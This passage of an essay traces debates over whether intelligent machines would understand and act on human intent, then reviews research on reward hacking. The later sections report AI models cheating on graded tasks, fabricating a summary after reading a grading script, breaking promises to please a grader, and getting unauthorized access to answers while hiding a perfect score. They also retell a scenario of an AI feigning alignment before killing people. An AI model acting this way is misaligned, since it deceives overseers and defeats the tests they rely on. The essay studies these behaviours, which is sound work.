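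Hofstadter was partly right, since a language model can't consciously use its chips' arithmetic to add two numbers. But it can do fast arithmetic by writing a short program and running it. Russell's scenario depends on whether a machine could have general intelligence without caring about the things people care about, not on whether it can do fast arithmetic. Mitchell writes, "I can't prove it, but I believe" that general intelligence can't be isolated from these apparent shortcomings.

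This is a strong form of the development claim, and it answers Russell more directly than Pinker's definition does. If objectives develop together with common sense, no generally intelligent machine fits the standard model, in which people supply the objective separately. But the argument may also give us reason to worry, because Mitchell's list of inseparable human qualities includes desires and "a strong sense of selfhood and autonomy", which could make a machine harder to control. Pinker's reassurance that a machine needn't inherit our drive for dominance is also weaker if human traits are inseparable. And many people who grew up in human society with normal common sense have used it to do terrible things.

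Mitchell (2021) offers more evidence in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. She describes four fallacies that make people overconfident about AI. The first three are that progress on a narrow task is a step toward general intelligence, that what is easy for us will be easy for machines, and that a program does whatever its human-sounding name suggests. The fourth is that intelligence is all in the brain, and she answers Bostrom and Russell when she discusses it. She cites research on embodied cognition, which holds that thinking depends on the body. For instance, brain structures for thought are closely linked to those for sensing and moving, and many abstract concepts seem to draw on physical experience. She writes that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the possibility of separating "pure rationality" from emotions and cultural biases.

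All this evidence comes from humans and other animals with a shared evolutionary history. It shows how intelligence fits together in us, but it is weak evidence about a machine built in another way. Mitchell words her own claim cautiously, saying it is "not at all clear" that these attributes can be separated.

The fallacy about names that Mitchell describes supports Russell's argument. It comes from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that researchers label a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" and then believe the label. He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. The same caution applies to the nanny's objective, which its designers labeled "happiness". Mitchell also describes shortcut learning, in which a system gives the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then fails when conditions change, as Yudkowsky's smile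 detector would.

### The 2021 debate over one word

Russell and Mitchell debated in person on the Munk Debates podcast episode *The quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks* (2021), dated February 3. According to the Computing Community Consortium, Russell said that AI needs a new foundation and that we don't know how long we have to build it. Mitchell replied that superintelligence was too far off to be a short-term existential risk, and that the risks to attend to were surveillance and biased or untrustworthy systems.

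Much of the debate was about the word "intelligence". *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, an essay by a listener, reports Mitchell's view that a truly intelligent machine would understand what we mean by an incomplete instruction. In her view, a machine that burned all the energy in the universe to carry out a simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, so its intelligence shouldn't be called superhuman. The listener thought that Russell meant the power to steer the future toward a wide variety of goals, while Mitchell meant something closer to being friendly and helpful. Her use may be nearer to ordinary English, but adopting it wouldn't make a powerful machine safer.

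A commenter on the essay added that an AI that understands what we mean by our instructions won't necessarily correct its trained goals to match what we intended, just as a person may learn what his parents wanted him to want and still keep his own desires.

### Müller and Cannon's two senses of intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) turn the dispute over the word "intelligence" into an argument. They reconstruct the case for existential risk from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They accept both, but only if "intelligence" means *general* intelligence in the first, like ours but greater, and *instrumental* intelligence in the second, which is skill at reaching a given goal. This change of meaning makes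 the case for existential risk invalid.

They then apply each meaning throughout the argument. General intelligence includes the ability to reflect on goals and revise them, as humans sometimes do, so it seems wrong that it could be combined with any goal. If intelligence is only instrumental, it is hard to explain how the machine becomes dangerous. A chess program deals only with the board. To threaten anyone, it must realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, which requires it to consider the world outside the game. But they argue that a machine that can do this should also be able to ask whether winning matters.

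Müller and Cannon illustrate this with a vastly improved Go program. It can supposedly think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They write that "the line seems to be arbitrary".

The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The Go program can consider every thought on the list without accepting them all. A more intelligent mind is less likely to accept, for example, that the moon is made of green cheese. The thought that killing all humans has negative utility is false if "utility" means the number of Go games won. If it means pleasure minus suffering, the program may agree that the thought is true but still not care about it.

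Häggström also shows that such a machine could reflect on its goal and even change it. Suppose a stronger AI tells a paperclip maximizer to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximizer obeys, the stronger AI will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, and if it refuses, the stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. The maximizer would agree, because agreeing leads to more paperclips. Without a bargain like that, it would usually keep its goal, because keeping it would lead to more paperclips.

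He concedes that this reasoning would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled any agent to act on them. He calls this the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is skeptical of it but doesn't rule it out, and he admits that his defense of stable goals is a little circular, since it assumes that such goals are possible.

Even the Tall Order wouldn't support the common-sense objection, because a machine that discovered moral truth would do what was right, which might not be what people meant. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments for the view that human extinction would be ethically best. Häggström notes that if morality required only maximizing pleasure, a superintelligence would have reason to replace us with something that feels more of it.

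Müller and Cannon have a stronger case against the assumption that a machine has one sharply defined final goal. Häggström's Go program has such a goal because he stipulates it. He says it is open to debate whether humans have final goals at all, and a trained machine's goals might be as unsettled as ours. They could then change as it reflected. Müller and Cannon end by acknowledging that they "could well be wrong somewhere" and that highly capable instrumental AI could do significant damage.

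### Where the critics stand in 2026

In September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote Slate Star Codex, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), but stood by his claim that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous", including the paperclip maximizer. He argued that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

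Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied by citing Pinker's past claims about AI. In 2022 Pinker had guessed that larger models wouldn't overcome failures such as not being able to add one trophy to two. In 2023 he noted that AI couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that it would improve exponentially. GPT-4 could add the trophies, and by the fall of 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Pinker clearly underestimated how fast AI would improve. But his mistake was about capability, and better common sense makes machines more likely to know what people mean.

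*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, November 2026) opens with the ending of "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander coauthored. In it, a superintelligent AI waits until people think they have solved alignment. It then develops cures for most diseases, and finally kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because they are in its way. Pinker finds such stories incredible, and many of the steps are open to doubt, but his two premises from 2018 don't apply to this one. The AI misunderstands nothing, and it behaves well while people are judging it, so ordinary testing might not expose it.

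Mitchell now writes mostly about how uneven AI systems are. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), she wrote that they perform extremely well "until, often unexpectedly, they don't". They may answer a question correctly but fail when it is reworded in a way that means the same to a human, or confidently summarize books that don't exist. Clever prompting can also get them to reveal information that their developers trained them to withhold.

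In 2019 Mitchell predicted that generally intelligent AI would take "many decades, if not centuries". Seven years later, the same systems can translate languages, write sonnets and forecast political events, and one has settled a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. Their abilities are uneven, which is a reason not to call them fully general, but centuries now looks far too long, and even many decades looks doubtful. They also gained these abilities without a body, a childhood or a need for sleep, which counts against the idea that general ability requires them. Her point about culture has held up better, since these systems learned mostly from things that people wrote.

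## Whether language models that understand intent act on it

Today's language models understand ordinary requests well, so researchers can check whether a system that understands what somebody meant also acts on it. Developers build these models in stages, and the models acquire most of their understanding at an earlier stage than their habits of behavior.

### How training produces understanding and behavior

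In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict text. Developers take a passage from a large collection of human writing and hide what comes next. The model assigns a probability to every word that might follow, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the word that did. Suppose the passage is an email asking a colleague to "clear the conference room by noon", and the hidden text is the reply. If the model treats the email as a request to remove the furniture, it will give too little probability to "OK, I'll tell the sales team to finish up." Training corrects such misunderstandings because they make the predictions worse.

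After this stage, a model is still a poor assistant. It may follow a question with three more questions, because exam papers list questions that way. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers. They also collect ratings from people or another model, and use reinforcement learning to make highly rated answers more common. Many now add tasks that a program can grade, such as coding problems with tests.

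Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the grader scores highly. Suppose a user wants a program that sorts any list, and the grader tests it on three lists. The model could write a real sorting program, or one that just prints stored answers for those three lists. If its real programs pass 60% of the time and the stored answers always pass, training will favor the stored answers, even if the model understands what the user wanted. That understanding may help it produce the stored answers, since it has to work out what the grader will check.

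This is an example of *reward hacking*, scoring well on the measure used to train or test a system without doing the task that the measure stands for. A subtler problem can arise even when the grader rewards the intended behavior. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, point out that a model pursuing the grader's approval then behaves just like a model pursuing the intended goal. Both receive the same reward in those cases, so training doesn't favor the one its developers want.

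The order of the stages does give the critics an argument, though. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares compare AI training to natural selection, which favored humans who spread their genes yet produced a species that uses contraception. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay he wrote shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic, replies that natural selection couldn't have made our ancestors want genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. A language model learns early what "helpfulness" and "honesty" mean. Carlsmith thinks this makes it more likely, though not certain, that these concepts will shape its motives. His argument gives the development claim a mechanism, which was missing from Mitchell's view that objectives grow out of human culture.

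### Barnett's argument about GPT-4

Everyday experience also supports the critics. People often give language models vague, badly worded instructions and mostly get what they wanted. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) observed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, generally did what he intended rather than what he literally said, and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. He argued that MIRI's researchers should take this as evidence that alignment is easier than they had thought.

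Barnett agreed that MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding human values, and he didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about them. He was writing about what MIRI called the value identification problem, the task of finding a usable function that takes any outcome and returns how good it is. An AI that merely understands human values doesn't provide such a function, because it might lie or stay silent. But GPT-4 would identify bad outcomes in plain text about as well as an average person. As evidence that MIRI had expected the problem to be hard, Barnett cited a 2017 talk in which Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called the scene "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and said that Mickey's objective had left out other things Mickey cared about.

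Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's post that he had never thought, at any time since 1996, that it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what a human would approve of. The hard part, he said, was shaping what it prefers. He made the same complaint in May 2024, in a note at the top of his old essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007). The essay imagines a device that makes any specified outcome happen but doesn't accept instructions in English. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building therefore defines his goal as her distance from the building's center. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air, which increases that distance. In the note, Yudkowsky says that people were misrepresenting this story as proof that he once thought machines would struggle to understand human values. He says it concerns how complex a thing an AI would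 have to *want*, rather than any limit on what it could predict.

The note is right that comprehension was never in dispute, but Barnett had said so too. He argues that the man got into trouble because he had to write his wish as a measurable quantity. If a machine can read "get my mother out safely" and judge proposed outcomes by it, that particular problem is mostly gone.

A language model that can judge what people want won't necessarily act on that judgment. One commenter summed up Barnett's proposal as a short piece of code that calls GPT and asks it what's good. Another replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" would be short code too, and nobody thinks that would solve alignment. The comparison is a little unfair to Barnett because, as others pointed out, a person on the phone would be slower than the AI and lack the context for its decisions, whereas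 a language model can be part of the system that makes them. But somebody still has to get the system to follow the answer, even when a different action would score better.

The dispute over timing was more productive. A commenter told Yudkowsky that he had clearly expected AIs to grasp human concepts only around the time they became superintelligent, too late for anyone to use that understanding. Some evidence supports this. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised the remark that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence, and Barnett quotes Bensinger admitting that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted GPT-4's skill with language so early. Someone on MIRI's side replied that deep learning makes matters worse overall, because nobody can see how the networks work, and that the things most worth instilling, such as a willingness to accept correction, are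 not ordinary human values and so are not in the training text. Somebody else answered that people write about those ideas too.

A year later Barnett restated his main point more simply. Many people around 2015, he said, had pictured an AI that rigidly followed a slightly flawed goal to a disastrous extreme, and language models usually don't behave like that. This seems correct for chatbots answering requests, but it is less accurate for models working toward a score.

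### Agents with goals in plain English

Philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini make a stronger claim than Barnett's in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). A *language agent* is a program built around a language model. It stores its goals, beliefs and plans as English sentences in a file and repeatedly prompts the model for its next action. In one experiment they describe, such agents lived in a simulated town called Smallville, and one spent a day persuading its neighbors to vote for it.

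Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare language agents with older systems. Researchers once wanted a robot to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones, so they rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. Another system, rewarded for hitting targets in a boat-racing game, circled a lagoon hitting the same ones instead of finishing the race. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that you could simply tell a language agent "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos" or "Try to win the race", and the model would use common sense to interpret the instruction. They also expect such agents to distinguish means from ends. An older agent that learned to open chests with keys went on collecting keys it had no use for, but they think a language agent would recognize that spare keys don't open anything.

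They illustrate the benefit by starting from an earlier estimate of about a 10% chance of catastrophe from losing control of general AI, if it arrives. Their arguments lower this to 1.9% or 0.05%, depending on how much weight they give them. The lower figures are no more reliable than the claim that giving an agent a goal in English "effectively eliminates" the problem of bad objectives.

That claim confuses an instruction with an objective. The sentence in the file becomes the agent's objective only if the agent's underlying model is disposed to follow it. The model gets that disposition from training, in which a grader assigns rewards. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves warn that training on human ratings is prone to go wrong. They mention a robot that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to hover its arm between the ball and the camera, which made its human raters think it had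 succeeded.

The two philosophers consider whether the underlying model might develop goals of its own. They think the danger is small because nobody tells the model that its outputs are driving an agent, and because any long-term plan would have to sit in the agent's readable memory. Their argument was more plausible in 2023 than it is now. Developers train current models heavily on the kind of coding work the models later do as agents, and the models often reason about their situation and who is checking their work. The philosophers also foresaw that companies would invest more in reinforcement learning if it improved performance, and companies have done so.

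### Cheating on tests

In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 often reward-hacked on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. A software engineer later repeated part of this work for a one-week course project. According to *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, o3 cheated in all 10 runs of a task about optimizing a training process. Clarifying the instructions didn't help, which is evidence against the view that the model had simply misread them. A different instruction, which said more about the situation, cut the cheating to 3 runs in 10. This was a small test of one task, and another language model judged what counted as cheating, but the drop suggests that o3 could do the work honestly and often didn't.

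*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight test situations in which a model can score well by doing something nobody wants. A sales agent can reach its quota by logging invalid sales. A customer service agent can offer the rating link to friendly customers and withhold it from angry ones. In a data-entry test, one of the task files is empty, and the model knows that the grading code only checks for an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed that an article it was supposed to summarize was missing, read the grading script, and made up a summary.

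Every leading model in the study cheated at least sometimes in most of the eight situations. Grok 4 cheated the most and the two Claude models the least. Some cases are debatable. In the coding tasks, for instance, one test expects a wrong output, and a model that writes code to pass it might think the user wants every test to pass. The invented summary is much harder to excuse as a misreading of what the user wanted.

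They also compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first more reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The second model cheated more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was much larger on coding tasks (301%) than on other tasks (43%), and coding problems were a large part of the training. Part of the increase may only reflect greater skill, because the weaker models sometimes couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat.

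Letting models think for longer did not reliably make them follow the user's intent, which bears directly on the idea that a cleverer machine would realize what people meant and do it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that all six of the same models cheated somewhat more with high reasoning effort than with low. For three of them the difference was within the margin of error, and every model cheated less in at least one situation. The two Claude models cheated as much or more when they didn't reason at all. Telling the models not to exploit a particular loophole, or giving them a way to decline the task, reduced cheating much more but didn't stop it entirely.

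### Following the grader or the developer

Cheating alone doesn't show what a model is aiming at, because the model might have picked up a few bad coding habits without any general tendency to please graders. Asking the model or reading its written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either, since a model can act on a belief it never states and its written reasoning often doesn't match what it does next. Højmark and colleagues at the safety group Apollo Research and at OpenAI therefore changed what models believed and watched whether their behavior changed.

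Researchers generated thousands of fake memos, news articles and papers describing a world in which OpenAI's automatic grader rewards one thing and some other party wants the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped, then gave both copies the same tasks. The documents never showed an AI acting on anyone's preferences, so the models had no such behavior to imitate. The conflict between the parties matters because developers choose the grader. A well-meaning model might take what the grader rewards as a clue to what its developers want, but not if it has also learned that they want the opposite.

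The researchers first tested the method on three models, each trained to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but the model trained to please users still slightly favored the grader in three of four tests.

They then studied four versions of o3 from different points in one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. In the simplest tests, the parties disagreed about trivial matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader, whether the other party was OpenAI's leadership, users or European law. When the grader wasn't involved, the versions differed much less in which party they favored.

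In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool. It then faced a coding task it could complete only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Broke its promise when it believed the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
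| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader in both conditions. After learning that OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, it still broke its promise 87% of the time, about as often as before it had seen any of the documents. After learning that the grader wanted honesty, it broke its promise only 9% of the time, even though it now believed that the leaders wanted the task finished. A tester who saw only the 9% would have thought the model trustworthy. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar pattern.

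In one run, the late version recalled that leadership regards any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that its answers are usually graded on whether the tests pass, planned to make the promise and break it, and wrote, "This is explicit deception". In another example, a user asked for an odd number, but visible data showed that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model gave an even number. Højmark and colleagues chose these examples because they were striking, but both are clear cases of a model understanding what somebody wanted and doing something else, which is enough to refute the motivation claim.

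They are weaker evidence against the development claim. They come from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and safety training might have changed the results. The fake documents could also have altered the models in unintended ways. The effect varies a lot between models. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, trained two models on coding tasks where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one style question, this training raised the shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

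### Newer models and training for intent

Models released in 2026 still do this. Højmark and colleagues cite METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same setup. They also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, which got unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task and then submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Doing that requires a fairly good idea of what people expect and what they would object to.

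Other evidence comes from models' internal activity rather than what they write. Anthropic monitored this activity in Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that the model was taking a grader into account in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. When researchers weakened the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behavior changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was influencing what it did.

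More encouragingly, the low rates for Claude models in the eight-situation study suggest that developers' choices make a difference, although those models date from 2025. Carlsmith complains that people worried about AI count every bad incident as evidence that alignment is hard but don't count all the good behavior as evidence that it is easy. He notes that fairly basic training has produced good behavior that carries over reasonably well to new situations. He also thinks that most of the bad behavior so far serves recognizable goals, such as finishing the task, and not the strange goals that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. That is fair, but Russell's argument doesn't depend on strange goals, since the machine in his climate example was also trying to finish its task.

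None of these models is superintelligent in every respect, so a critic could still hope that a much more capable one would behave better. OpenAI isn't relying on that hope. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), the company made faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. It is also exploring training methods meant to teach models why the Spec's principles matter.

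Such training still needs a way to score how faithful a model is. Højmark and colleagues worry that a model already inclined to please graders would learn only that graders now reward faithfulness. It would then pass the usual tests, since it would expect them to reward faithfulness too. To tell whether the model is faithful or only pleasing graders, developers would have to see what it does when it believes the grader rewards something else.
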